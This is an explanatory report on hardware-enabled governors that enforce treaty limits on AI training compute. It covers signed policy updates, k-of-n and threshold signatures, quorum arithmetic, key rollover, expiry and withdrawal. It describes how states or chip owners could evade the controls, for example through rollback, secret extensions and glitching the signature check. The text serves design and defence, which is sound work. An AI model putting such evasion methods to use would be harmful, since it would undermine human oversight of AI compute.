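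If the new cap applies to everyone immediately, the governors stop the run on 10 June, when it is 84% complete. The developer has wasted much of the money but still has a model trained up to the new limit.

If the cap in force on a run's start date continues to apply, the run finishes normally. Similarly, under MARPOL and SOLAS, changes to the rules on ship structure normally apply only to ships whose construction starts after the change. But some shipowners had keels laid early to avoid stricter engine rules that began in 2016. A developer could likewise start dozens of tiny runs on 31 March and continue them years later under the old cap. To prevent this, the treaty would have to require each run to have a signed permit fixing its code, maximum size and latest finishing date.

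A third option is to apply the cap that will be in force on the run's planned finishing date. Under a published schedule, the developer would know in February that a run ending in late June could use at most 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and could plan a smaller run. This seems the fairest rule for scheduled cuts, because it wastes no computation and gives no advantage for starting early. If the run finished late, the governor would apply the next cap as well.

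The start-date rule can't work for urgent cuts, which nobody can plan for. Suppose a developer has a permit under that rule, and on 1 May the Director-General lowers the cap to 3 × 10^23 for thirty days. The developer's run has already used about 4.6 × 10^23. Exempting the run would undermine the urgent power, since the largest current runs may be the reason for the cut. Cancelling it would be excessive if the Council later let the change lapse. The governors could instead pause the run and keep the partly trained model encrypted. If the cut lapsed on 31 May, the developer could resume and finish on 29 July, provided the permit extended the deadline by the length of the pause.

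The draft treaty's articles on thresholds and training have no transition rule for runs already in progress when a threshold falls, but they contain some of the necessary powers. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, the technical body can pause one run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe to continue. A party that discovers a run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. Read literally, this requirement could also apply to a run that was legal until the threshold fell, so the developer would depend on the technical body's discretion. Negotiators could avoid many disputes by writing a rule for unfinished runs into the policy before the first threshold reduction.

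## How could rival states jointly sign a policy update?

However a treaty revises its threshold, the new number has to reach the chips, and a governor should accept it only if the right states have approved it. Suppose five states, A to E, sign updates, and any four signatures are enough. They have agreed to lower the cap on training runs from 10^24 to 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

### From agreed text to a running chip

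Programmers first put the new cap into the policy and compile it into the file that governors will install. Each state then compiles the policy itself and computes a hash of the result with a standard function such as SHA-256, which always outputs 32 bytes. If all five hashes match, the states have the same file. This works only if compiling the same source always produces an identical file, which takes some care to arrange.

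Each state then reviews the update on its own. Its engineers run the treaty's agreed test cases and search for jobs whose verdict would change. If the state approves, officials sign the update with a private key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures without releasing the key. The module should have no network connection, so an attacker can't reach it remotely.

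Once the package has four signatures, it can travel by any route, because a governor will detect any alteration. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that the chips therefore need no internet connection. A courier could carry the update to an isolated data centre on a disk, or the site could receive it through a data diode, a link that physically lets data flow in only one direction, so no secrets can leave through it. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the design, Davidad suggests sending new rules through data diodes as often as every ten minutes, so that authorities could respond to an AI emergency. Four governments couldn't review new code that quickly, but they could approve an emergency policy in advance and release it when needed.

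Finally, the governor checks the signatures, raises its version counter and restarts under the new policy. An owner with physical access can attack the signature check. *Technical Options* describes an attacker who replaces the firmware and then disturbs the device's voltage at the moment of the check, so that it wrongly succeeds. Requiring four signatures instead of one doesn't help, because the attacker bypasses the whole check. A common defence is to repeat the check several times and compare the results.

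### What must the signatures cover?

*Technical Options* includes short pseudocode for k-of-n approval. The function takes a firmware file, a list of signatures, the authorised signers' public keys and the number k. It computes the file's SHA-256 hash, skips unknown and repeated signers, and returns "true" as soon as it finds k valid signatures. It identifies signers by name, so a state whose key appeared under two names would count twice, but compiling the list of signers carefully prevents this.

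The bigger problem is that the states sign only the firmware's hash. If the firmware file contains a version number and an expiry date, the hash covers them, but the function never reads them. It would accept any firmware that four states had ever signed, including last year's policy or a version for a different type of chip. If the cap were in a separate parameter file, the function wouldn't protect it. The pseudocode is only a sketch, and *Technical Options* discusses rollback protection and expiry elsewhere, but a real governor would need to check the signatures, version, expiry date, chip type and any separate parameter file together.

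The Update Framework, an open specification for secure software updates, lists attacks that can succeed even when every signature is genuine. Google's Fuchsia operating system uses a variant of the framework, as its *Software Update System* explains, and Uptane applies the same approach to vehicle control units. Most of these attacks have a treaty equivalent. The states can prevent them by signing a short message that describes the whole update, using the fields below.

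| Field in the signed message | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Purpose, such as "live policy" or "test build" | An owner installs a test build that permits everything |
| Version number | An owner goes back to an older, looser policy |
| Hash of the previous message | Two groups of chips follow different series of updates, and nobody notices |
| Chip class | A policy without training limits, meant for small chips, ends up on large ones |
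| Hash of the code, with the parameters | An owner combines new code with an old, looser cap |
| Start and expiry dates | An owner keeps an old policy indefinitely by never delivering a newer one |
| Signers' public keys and quorum rules | A state that has left the treaty continues to approve updates |

The version number also needs protection from large jumps. If attackers with enough stolen keys signed an update with the highest number that the counter can hold, the chip could never accept another update. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack. For its own list of trusted keys, it requires each new version number to be exactly one higher than the last. A governor could apply the same rule to policies. If updates were quarterly, a chip that had spent two years in storage would then have to process the eight updates it had missed, but it would need only their short signed messages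 and the newest code.

The pseudocode below adds these checks.

```
accept(m, previous, signatures):        # m is the new signed message
    if m.purpose != LIVE_POLICY:            return REJECT
    if m.chip_class != MY_CHIP_CLASS:       return REJECT
    if m.version != previous.version + 1:   return REJECT
    if m.predecessor != hash(previous):     return REJECT

    approvers = empty set
    for (state, signature) in signatures:
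        key = previous.signers[state]
        if key exists and verify(key, m, signature):
            add state to approvers

    kind = compare(m, previous)             # what actually changed
    if approvers meet previous.quorum[kind]:
        return ACCEPT
    return REJECT
```

Before running the new policy, the governor also checks that the code matches its hash and that the newest message has not expired. The `compare` step is there because some changes may need fewer signatures than others. The governor has to determine the type of change from the contents, because if it relied on a label, a few states could pass off a new program as a small parameter change.

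### Separate signatures or one shared signature?

In the flexHEG design, each state has its own key. The chip stores five public keys, and each update arrives with at least four signatures. The alternative is a threshold signature, for which the chip stores one public key and checks one signature. Each state has only a share of the matching private key, and four states must cooperate to sign.

The usual way to split a key is Shamir secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. A small example with three states, any two of which can act, shows how it works. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Let the secret be 7, choose the random number 3, and draw the line

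$$f(x) = 7 + 3x \pmod{11}$$

The three states receive the points $f(1) = 10$, $f(2) = 2$ and $f(3) = 5$. One point reveals nothing, because for every possible secret there is exactly one line through that point. Two points determine the line. The first two states can calculate the secret as

$$f(0) = 2 \times f(1) - f(2) = 20 - 2 = 18 \equiv 7 \pmod{11}$$

So the secret is a weighted sum of the shares, here with weights of 2 and −1. For a 4-of-5 rule, the line becomes a cubic curve, which takes four points to determine. Real systems replace 11 with a prime of about 76 digits.

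Whoever draws the line knows the secret and could sign updates alone, and rival states are unlikely to trust anyone with that power. Distributed key generation removes the need for a single party to draw the line. Each state draws its own random line and privately sends every other state one point on it. Suppose the lines are $7 + 3x$, $4 + 5x$ and $9 + x$. The first state adds the three values at $x = 1$, which are 10, 9 and 10, and gets 29, or 7 modulo 11. The others do the same at $x = 2$ and $x = 3$. Their shares now lie on the sum of the three lines, $9 + 9x$, so the secret is 9. No state knows the secret, because none has seen all three lines. In practice, the states also publish cryptographic commitments to their lines, so that the others can detect a false point.

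The states must then sign without ever putting the secret together. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify a way to do this. In the first round, each signer $i$ generates two one-time random numbers, $d_i$ and $e_i$, and publishes commitments to them. In the second round, each signer receives the message and everyone's commitments, and returns

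$$z_i = d_i + \rho_i e_i + c\,\lambda_i s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the signer's share, $\lambda_i$ is its weight, and $c$ and $\rho_i$ are numbers calculated from the message and the commitments. A coordinator adds up the results. Since the weighted shares sum to the secret $s$,

$$\sum_i z_i = r + c\,s, \qquad \text{where } r = \sum_i (d_i + \rho_i e_i)$$

The joint signature has the same form as an ordinary signature made by one person with the key $s$, so the chip needs no special software to check it.

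The coordinator learns no secrets, and the states can replace it by sending their messages directly to each other. One malformed contribution spoils the signature, but the other signers can identify who sent it and try again without that state. Restoring a signing device from a backup would be dangerous because the device could reuse a one-time number, which can expose the key. Connolly and colleagues advise signers to validate each message before signing it. In a treaty, each state should compute the hash from the file it reviewed, because nobody can tell from a 32-byte hash what they are approving.

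### Which method suits a treaty?

| | Separate signatures | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Anyone can see which states approved | The signature looks the same whichever states took part |
| Changing members | Every governor needs a new list of keys | The states can redistribute shares and keep the public key, but any four old shares still work |
| Cost to the chip | Five stored keys and four checks | One stored key and one check |
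| Losing a key or share | Four states continue, and chips need a replacement key | Four states continue and can recreate the missing share |

Separate signatures look better for a treaty between rivals. If an update turns out to be harmful, each government will want proof of who approved it. States that use FROST could keep records of the signing session, but the signature alone wouldn't show which of them had signed. Expelling a member is also safer with separate keys. Under a threshold scheme, an expelled state and three others that had kept their old shares could still sign updates that every chip would accept, unless the chips switched to a new public key.

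The saving on the chip hardly matters. An Ed25519 signature, a common type, takes 64 bytes, so four take 256 bytes, and the chip checks them only when an update arrives.

Threshold signatures could still be useful within a bloc. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states, which might otherwise have little reason to join, could act together as one signer. The group could split a single key among its members and sign with FROST. It could then change its internal voting rules without modifying the chips.

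### How many states should have to sign?

The number of signatures to require depends on how many signers might cheat or be unavailable. Let $n$ be the number of signers, $k$ the number of signatures required, and $f$ the number of dishonest or absent signers the system should tolerate. A signer with a stolen key counts as dishonest.

Two updates conflict if they have the same version number but different contents. An honest state signs only one of them, while a dishonest state may sign both. Each update needs $k$ signatures, which makes $2k$ in total from only $n$ signers, so at least $2k - n$ signers must have signed both. Two conflicting updates therefore can't both gain approval if

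$$2k - n > f$$

With $n = 5$ and $k = 4$, at least three states would have to sign both updates, so it would take three dishonest states to get both approved. States A, B and C could sign both versions, show one to D and the other to E, and collect an honest signature on each. They could then install the looser version at home and send the stricter one to everyone else.

For updates to continue when $f$ signers are absent, the remaining $n - f$ must be enough, so

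$$n - k \ge f$$

A 4-of-5 rule still works if one signer is absent, but not if two are. Combining the two conditions gives $n > 3f$, where $n$ is the number of signers and $f$ is the number that might be dishonest or absent. A treaty therefore needs at least four signers to withstand one such signer, and seven to withstand two.

To block an update, states must leave fewer than $k$ signatures available. If $b$ states refuse, $n - b$ remain, and $n - b < k$ requires

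$$b \ge n - k + 1$$

Aarne and Petrie say a major state can block new rules with $n - k$ votes, but it needs $n - k + 1$. Under a 4-of-5 rule, four states can still approve an update if one refuses, so one vote ($n - k$) isn't enough to block it. Under a unanimity rule, $n - k$ is zero, but a state needs one vote to block an update.

| Rule | Signers that two conflicting updates must share | Dishonest signers it withstands | Absent signers it survives | Votes needed to block |
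|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The correction affects how states would negotiate their votes. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on being able to block new rules, since the others could otherwise approve a policy that mainly slows down one country's chips. If five states have one vote each and an update needs four votes, no state can block it alone. The treaty could instead give two major powers two votes each and three other states one vote each, and require six of the seven votes. Two votes would then be enough to block an update, so either major power could do it alone.

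These calculations treat signers as independent, but allies may cheat together. Suppose two rival blocs have three signing states each, and any four of the six can approve an update. Two conflicting updates could then both be approved with only two signers in common. One bloc could sign both versions with all three of its keys and get one honest signature for each from the other bloc. It would be safer to require at least two signatures from each bloc. Each version would then need two of the honest bloc's three signatures, so even if the whole other bloc cheated, at least one honest state would have to sign both versions, which it won't do. With separate signatures, a governor can easily check this rule. A single threshold signature can't prove the rule was met, because it shows only that enough signers took part.

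Two conflicting signatures from one state prove that it cheated, but only if someone finds both. Proving that a state has never signed a second version is much harder. *Technical Options* says this would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the state's key. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping the keys inside governors, which would number each signature and refuse to sign a conflicting update. They leave the details to further research. The keys would have to be generated inside the governors, or a state could keep a copy elsewhere.

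### Different quorums for different changes

Letting fewer states approve a parameter change than a code change, as *Technical Options* suggests, makes routine changes faster but weakens the protection against conflicts. If one update needs $k_1$ signatures and a conflicting one needs $k_2$, the condition becomes

$$k_1 + k_2 - n > f$$

Suppose code changes need four of five signatures and parameter changes need three. Two conflicting parameter changes could then have only one signer in common, so a single dishonest state could help both pass by signing both. The states could limit the damage by using the lower quorum only to tighten a cap. Both versions would then be stricter than the old policy, and an owner who installed the looser one would gain little. Loosening a cap or changing the code would still take four signatures.

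The Update Framework similarly separates decisions by giving four roles their own keys and signature thresholds. The root role specifies which keys to trust, and the targets role approves the files. The snapshot role records which versions belong together, so nobody can combine an old file with a new one. The timestamp role regularly signs a statement of what is current, so a device can detect when somebody is withholding updates. An automated system signs these statements with a key that stays online, but someone who stole that key could not use it to approve software.

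A treaty could use this division by having four states sign policies with offline keys after weeks of checking, while an automated service regularly issues short-lived operating licences. In *Technical Options*, each licence can name the oldest policy version that a chip may run. The service's key would need limits, though, because anyone who stole it could issue licences requiring a version that doesn't exist, which would stop every chip. A governor can prevent this by accepting a minimum version only if the licence comes with a message for that version signed by four states.

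The Update Framework assumes that the device's owner wants the updates and that the attacker is on the network. Under a treaty, the owner may be the attacker and may refuse a new policy, so the old policy also has to expire.

### A quorum that can change the quorum

Davidad wants the mechanism to include "a quorum to change the quorum". One state or a few allies could then start the system, and others could join later without new chips. For example, chips might leave the factory with only the American key, require both American and Chinese signatures once China joined, and later require signatures from any four of five members. Each new member would first need evidence that the earlier signers had not installed something hidden.

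The Update Framework requires a new list of keys to have enough signatures under both the old list and the new one. Suppose state F replaces state E under a 4-of-5 rule. The signatures of A, B, C and D satisfy both requirements, so F never has to use its key. An error in the copy of F's public key would then go unnoticed until F tried to sign an update. A treaty should therefore also require a signature from every new member.

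The number of signatures needed to change the list of signers matters even more. If it took only four of five, four states could expel the fifth. If the rule then became three of four, three states could expel another, and a small group could end up in control even though every step was valid. Requiring all five signatures prevents this, but if state E lost its key, the list could never change again, and if another state then lost its key, all updates would end. Letting the other four choose E's replacement key would be unsafe, because they could install one of their own under E's name. One solution is for each state to register a backup key in advance, keep it in a different place, and use it only to replace the first.

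Losing control of several keys is worse than losing access to them. According to The Update Framework, recovering safely is nearly impossible once attackers have enough root keys to meet the threshold, because they may already have taken over the devices. The states would then have to replace the keys another way, which for sealed governors could mean visiting every data centre.

### How the internet replaces its most trusted key

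The internet's domain name system has a key that devices all over the world must trust. The system translates names such as example.com into network addresses, and a security extension adds signatures to the answers. Each level authenticates the keys of the level below it. Wijayatunga (2026) explains in *Root Zone KSK Rollover* that the top level, the root, has nothing above it, so devices must obtain its public key in some other trusted way. A governor has the same problem with its first list of signers. Aarne and Petrie expect the manufacturer to install those keys during assembly, so the states would need to inspect this step or check the keys on randomly chosen chips.

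ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, uses the root key in formal ceremonies, including one in El Segundo, California, pictured in Branscombe's *Key change* (2026). At least three of seven volunteers from different countries must bring credentials that unlock a hardware security module. Staff follow a published script, and anyone can watch the recording. States could hold similar ceremonies to create and use their own keys, with observers from the other side.

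However, the module contains the whole key and the volunteers' credentials only unlock it, so this is not a threshold signature. Both sites that hold the key are in the United States. Users have to trust the module's manufacturer and the organisation that runs the building, which rival states probably wouldn't accept for a policy that can stop their chips. It would be better for each state to keep its own key on its own territory.

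The root key also shows how long a replacement can take. The original plan was to change it every three years, but after the first change in 2018, the next took until 2026. ICANN attributes the delay to the pandemic, which forced people to attend ceremonies remotely, and to an upgrade of the security modules. According to slides from NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' group, ICANN also generated a replacement key in 2023 but abandoned it because the hardware was reaching the end of its life.

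According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the current key entered the root zone on 11 January 2025 and took over signing on 11 October 2026. In between, devices that update their keys automatically had to observe the new key for 30 days before trusting it. More than 95% of the devices that report their status had adopted it by July 2026. The switch went as planned, though ICANN received reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. The old key remains valid until 11 January 2027.

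A treaty could probably change its keys faster, because chips whose policies expire every three months must receive an update in that time. But it should still allow the same kind of overlap, because if the old keys stopped working before every chip had received the new ones, lawful chips would be cut off from updates.

### Will the signatures outlast the chips?

A chip may stay in use for many years after its first public keys are set at assembly. FROST and most older signature methods rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Anyone with one could calculate the private keys from the public ones and sign any policy. States could replace ordinary keys through an update, but they could not replace the start-up code that checks the firmware, because it is fixed in the hardware. If that code accepts only the older signatures, the chip will remain vulnerable. Davidad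 therefore recommends including from the start hardware for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers.

States that sign an update separately can already use post-quantum signatures. In 2024 the American standards agency NIST published two standards for them, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. A third, FN-DSA, is in draft, and in May 2026 NIST advanced nine more candidates to a third round, according to Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to round 3 of NIST's Additional Digital Signatures process*. Post-quantum signatures are larger than conventional ones, but four ML-DSA signatures at the middle security level take only about 13 kilobytes.

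The states could also require signatures under both standards on every update, so that a forger would have to break both. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. With the smallest version of SLH-DSA, the four pairs of signatures would take about 45 kilobytes, still small for an update that arrives every few months.

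Post-quantum threshold signatures are much less mature. FROST works because signers can multiply their shares by the Shamir weights and add up the results. In ML-DSA the secret numbers must stay small, and the weights can make them very large. A signer also has to discard any attempt that would leak information about the key, which is harder when several signers each contribute part of the signature. By 2025 researchers had found ways around these problems, but some made the signatures about five times larger, and others changed the method so much that standard software couldn't check the result. Constructions that produce standard ML-DSA signatures work best for small groups, which would suit a treaty with five signers.

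NIST is still collecting proposals. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited submissions in January 2026, and NIST had received 60 preliminary entries by October. It lists three that produce ML-DSA signatures (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS), two based on hash functions, and one for FALCON, the method behind the draft FN-DSA standard. The Mithril and TALUS teams report patents or pending patents that may apply, which could complicate an open design meant for every country to build. As of late November, NIST had not confirmed the deadlines for full specifications and working code, so a standard is probably years away.

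## What happens when the signing states disagree, stall or withdraw?

Aarne and Petrie think a simple arrangement for policy updates would work. Every signing state must approve a change. Each policy expires after a set period, for example three months, and a chip then locks until its owner installs a newer policy. If the states can't agree on a new policy in time, a majority of them can extend the current one. Each rule prevents one problem but gives some states a new way to pressure the others.

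| Rule | What it prevents | What a state can now do |
|---|---|---|
| All signing states approve changes | A majority writes rules against one member | Veto any change, including a repair |
| Policies expire | Owners keep an old, looser policy | Refuse to sign until the others make concessions |
| A majority can extend a policy | One state locks everyone's chips | Join with allies to extend an old policy in secret |

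The lifetime can change over time. Aarne and Petrie suggest about one month for the earliest versions, so that the states can fix bugs quickly, and longer periods once the firmware is stable. The states could shorten the lifetimes again if AI later develops very fast. The chip should measure a lifetime by date rather than running time, because an owner could otherwise leave the chip unused and keep the remaining time for later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns of the same problem with licences.

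### A veto that keeps old rules in force

Suppose five states sign policy updates, and one vetoes a cut to the compute cap. The other four can't pass the cut, but any three states can extend the old policy every three months. The old cap can therefore stay in place for years while better algorithms make it less effective.

Aarne and Petrie point out that when every state has a veto, the state most willing to take risks determines how much risk the whole system accepts. Adding more signing states protects better against abuse but also makes it more likely that one of them will tolerate a lot of risk.

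If four signatures were enough, E alone couldn't block the cut, but the other four could also use that power against E, for example to make a leading AI developer share its technology. Some states might welcome this as protection against any one country becoming too powerful, especially if they don't know which country that will be.

Another remedy would be to have each extension also lower the cap, so that a state that wanted looser rules would gain nothing by stalling. However, a state that wanted stricter rules would then have a reason to stall, so the automatic cut would have to be close to what the states might have agreed to anyway.

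### A threat to let the chips lock

If policies expired and nobody could extend them, any state could wait until the last week and demand concessions for its signature. A threat not to sign would be most credible from a state with few governed chips, since it would lose little if all governed chips locked. Aarne and Petrie consider a more dangerous case, in which a state has found a way around the rules on its own chips. By refusing to sign, it could disable its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

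Extensions reduce this danger, but states can abuse them in two ways. If an extension needs $e$ of $n$ signatures, any $e$ states can extend a policy without telling the others, and any $n - e + 1$ states can block an extension. These two numbers add up to $n + 1$, so making one abuse harder makes the other easier. With five states and a one-signature rule, all five would have to refuse before the chips locked, but any state could extend an old policy by itself. Under a majority rule, either abuse would take three states. With only three signing states, two would be enough for either, and they could make demands of the third.

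Some states might want this leverage. Aarne and Petrie note that a group could use it to demand a fairer share of AI's benefits or a higher standard of safety. They also consider accepting the veto openly, on the grounds that AI development affects everyone and should continue only with the consent of all the major states. The veto would be easier to accept if a deadlock stopped only research chips, while those serving hospitals and businesses continued under limited rules. But the two uses are hard to separate, because some chips used for reinforcement learning appear only to be running a finished model.

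### An extension that the other states don't know about

Suppose all five states approve a stricter policy on 1 March to replace one that expires on 31 March. A, B and C then sign an extension of the old policy, and a courier takes it to a few isolated data centres. The chips there receive valid signatures and cannot detect that a newer policy exists, so they continue under the old policy while chips everywhere else follow the stricter one.

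Aarne and Petrie propose three remedies, which the states could combine. One is to require more signatures to extend a policy. If A, B and C are allies, it would be most useful to require at least one signature from each rival bloc. No bloc could then extend a policy secretly, but any bloc could lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

The states could also require every chip to attest which version it is running, with rollback protection to stop it from returning to the old one. A cheating state might then report that some chips had disappeared in transit when it had sent them to a secret data centre. If each chip also needed an operating licence, the states could rebuild some trust by proving that nobody had issued licences to the missing chips. But Petrie and colleagues warn that proving nobody issued a licence is technically harder than proving somebody did.

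The remaining option is to keep each state's signing key inside a governor that will not sign conflicting messages. This could prevent the secret extension without giving anyone more power to lock chips.

### When one state has already escaped the rules

Now suppose E discovers a software flaw that lets it remove the limits from all its chips within days. The other states find out and write a patch. Under the basic configuration, the patch needs E's signature, and E refuses. The others can extend the flawed policy or let their chips lock, but they can't legally remove the limits from their own chips to keep up. Aarne and Petrie say that even the possibility of such a disadvantage could make chip-enforced rules unacceptable to many key states.

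A lower quorum would make security patches easier to approve, but it could also let changes to the rules through, because a governor can't reliably distinguish the two. The patch also might not help much with the chips that have already escaped, because E controls their software and can decline to install it. It would mainly stop other owners from using the same flaw.

The treaty could instead let any four states sign a release that lifts the limits on every chip. This would end the agreement, but it would prevent four states from staying bound while the fifth pulled ahead. The release would have to cover the accused state's chips too, because otherwise four states could invent an accusation to free themselves while the fifth stayed bound. A general release is dangerous, though, because a mistaken accusation could start an AI race in a single day. The states could require a short delay and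 an inspection first, if they were willing to give the accused state the extra time.

### What should an expired chip still be able to do?

A baseline ruleset makes expiry less drastic because the chip falls back to a small set of always-permitted computations instead of locking. Petrie and colleagues compare this baseline to a bill of rights. A threat to withhold signatures would be much less effective if most everyday uses of AI could continue, and Aarne and Petrie think the states might then not need extensions. A state that had lost a vote could also reject the new policy and run only what the baseline permits, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept this for long, because it would be shut out of frontier research.

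The baseline has to be low enough to be safe while still leaving the chips useful. Ansari notes that RAND's fallback to 1% of normal speed resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features of a chip. But slowing the chips down would not be enough, because 100,000 H100s at 1% speed do as much work as 1,000 at full speed and would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. The baseline would also need to cap how many chips can work together and limit their links to the outside.

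Even a sensible cap may become unsafe as better algorithms let small clusters train increasingly capable models. The states couldn't lower a baseline they had promised never to change.

The states couldn't reliably repair the fallback version either. The promise is credible only if no combination of signatures can override it, which also blocks corrections. According to *Technical Options*, the states could patch a security flaw in the fallback version only with the users' cooperation. The users with the most to gain from the flaw would be the least likely to cooperate, and they could even let their normal policy expire on purpose to return their chips to the flawed fallback.

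One compromise is to guarantee the baseline for a fixed period, such as three years, and then renew it with any corrections. Owners would have less certainty, but a mistake would not last for the whole life of the chip.

### Promises about future rules

The easiest promise to implement is a ratchet, which lets owners ignore any update, so the rules can only become more permissive. Owners wouldn't need to worry that a later policy would make their chips report to a foreign authority. But a ratchet would leave some bugs unpatched and prevent the states from adding new kinds of control.

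Aarne and Petrie suggest a way to encourage updates without forcing them. Chips used for research could share an advanced model only with chips that proved they were running a recent version, so an owner who wanted the model would have to update first. The restriction wouldn't affect an owner who was content with older models or had trained a new one on the outdated chips.

Davidad, who devised flexHEG, wants updates to be able to restrict future policies permanently, so that governments can make credible promises about what they won't do with the system. This would need a part of the firmware that nobody can change. Petrie and colleagues object that the people with the power to set the rules may not choose to limit that power.

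Some promises are also hard to define. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ban on rules that favour or harm particular states. Almost any compute cap affects some states more than others, so a governor couldn't apply that ban without a precise test of unfairness.

Even a promise that can be defined may turn out to be a mistake. Suppose the states permanently forbid any policy that requires a chip to send data out, then discover that owners can keep expired licences alive by slowing down the chips' clocks. A good replacement would be a licence issued in response to a fresh random number from the chip, but the ban would rule this out because the chip has to send that number out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which describes a design with thousands of small licence-checking circuits on each chip, estimates that sending this data would take about 10 kilobytes of output.

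### Three months or ten minutes?

Davidad's proposal to update policies about every ten minutes would allow some 13,000 updates in three months. But issuing a new policy quickly has little effect if owners can keep using the old one, so the maximum delay depends on how long the old policy remains valid.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the Director-General make emergency cuts that last thirty days. Suppose the chips accept such a cut with the Director-General's signature alone, and each policy lasts 90 days from its installation. If owners installed their policies on evenly spread dates and replace them only when they expire, only a third of the chips will ever load the cut, because it will lapse before the rest need a new policy.

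A common expiry date wouldn't solve this. If all policies expired on 31 March and the Director-General announced a cut on 1 February, the cut would lapse in early March, before any chip had to load it.

More generally, let $L$ be the policy's lifetime and $D$ the length of the emergency, both in days. With evenly spread dates, the average share of chip time that the cut covers is

$$\frac{D}{2L} \ \text{ if } L \ge D, \qquad 1 - \frac{L}{2D} \ \text{ if } L < D$$

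The table applies this to a thirty-day cut. The last column assumes 10^15 FLOP/s per chip.

| Policy lifetime | Chip time that the cut covers | Work that 100,000 H100s can do before they must update |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 17% | 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 30 days | 50% | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 7 days | 88% | 6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 day | 98% | 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10 minutes | Almost 100% | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |

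A cluster of 100,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, so even a daily update could be too late to stop a run of that size. This supports Davidad's case for very fast updates. But if policies also expired after ten minutes, an hour's interruption in the broadcast or an hour's disagreement among the signers would stop every chip. Davidad also wants the policies to be public, so that nobody has a secret way to shut down an owner's chips. An owner with ten minutes to read a new policy would learn why the chips were about to stop but could do little about it.

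A safer design would let the full policy last three months and have a short signed bulletin confirm the current cap every few minutes. If the bulletins stopped, the chips could keep running small jobs and pause only the largest ones. The states would also have to agree beforehand how far a bulletin could lower the cap, in case somebody stole the signing key.

The bulletins could travel through one-way data diodes, but licences issued in response to a random number could not, because the chip has to send the number out first. Fast updates through a diode therefore depend on a reliable clock inside the enclosure.

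### Can a state still leave?

Most arms-control treaties let a state withdraw. Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives each party this right "in exercising its national sovereignty" if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state doesn't need anyone's permission, but it must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain what those events are.

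Governed chips would complicate withdrawal. Suppose E gives notice and leaves three months later. Its chips would still contain governors, and they would lock when their policy expired unless the remaining states signed an extension. E would be legally free of the treaty, but its data centres would depend on four foreign governments. E could also veto every change to the remaining states' policy, because its key would still be on the list of signers. If changing the list took all five signatures, E could block its own removal.

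The treaty could avoid the second problem by having each state, when it joins, sign its own removal from the list, to take effect if it leaves. Whether the departing state's chips should become free or stay locked is a political choice. If they become free at the end of the notice period, the governors only prevent the state from leaving suddenly. If they stay locked, the right to withdraw has little practical value.

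Scher and colleagues choose something close to the second option, but without relying on the chips. Their draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to hand over its large AI clusters or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, other states could still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force if they had credible evidence that that state was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft, including kill switches that the United States and China would install in each other's clusters, and chips that need continuing approval from several countries.

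North Korea has been cited as a reason for making withdrawal hard. In 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the notice just before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, as if the notice had only been paused. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that many other parties don't recognise this withdrawal. A policy for chips would have to specify in advance whether a suspended notice period resumes where it stopped or starts again.

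Finke recommends a much shorter notice period of four months, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to catch up with them. The figure comes from the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. This notice period is fairly short for a treaty and would be at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements.

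Finke assumes that no state can switch off another's chips, and argues that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. Aarne and Petrie, by contrast, see an advantage in rules that states can't cancel. A country with a strong military that is falling behind in AI might fear that its rivals will leave the agreement once they are far enough ahead. Rules that its rivals couldn't cancel would give that country a lasting say in how AI develops, and less reason to use its military strength while it still can.

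Chip-producing states could still withdraw slowly by making new chips without governors. Aarne and Petrie think the delay would give the other states time to react. They add that no single state currently has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips, and that a treaty could deliberately keep it that way. Countries that import all their chips could withdraw this way only if they found a willing supplier, so they would give up much more by joining than the producers would, and would probably demand something in return.

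A major power seems unlikely to let its rivals decide indefinitely whether its data centres can operate. Petrie and colleagues propose a more acceptable arrangement, in which each state binds its own chips to a set of rules for a fixed time and proves to the others that it can't undo this early. A state might commit for a year at a time and renew three months before the end. If it didn't renew, the others would have three months' warning, the same as under the NPT, and no foreign government could keep its chips locked after the year ended. No state wants to commit first, so they could take turns, each binding a small part of its chips in every round.

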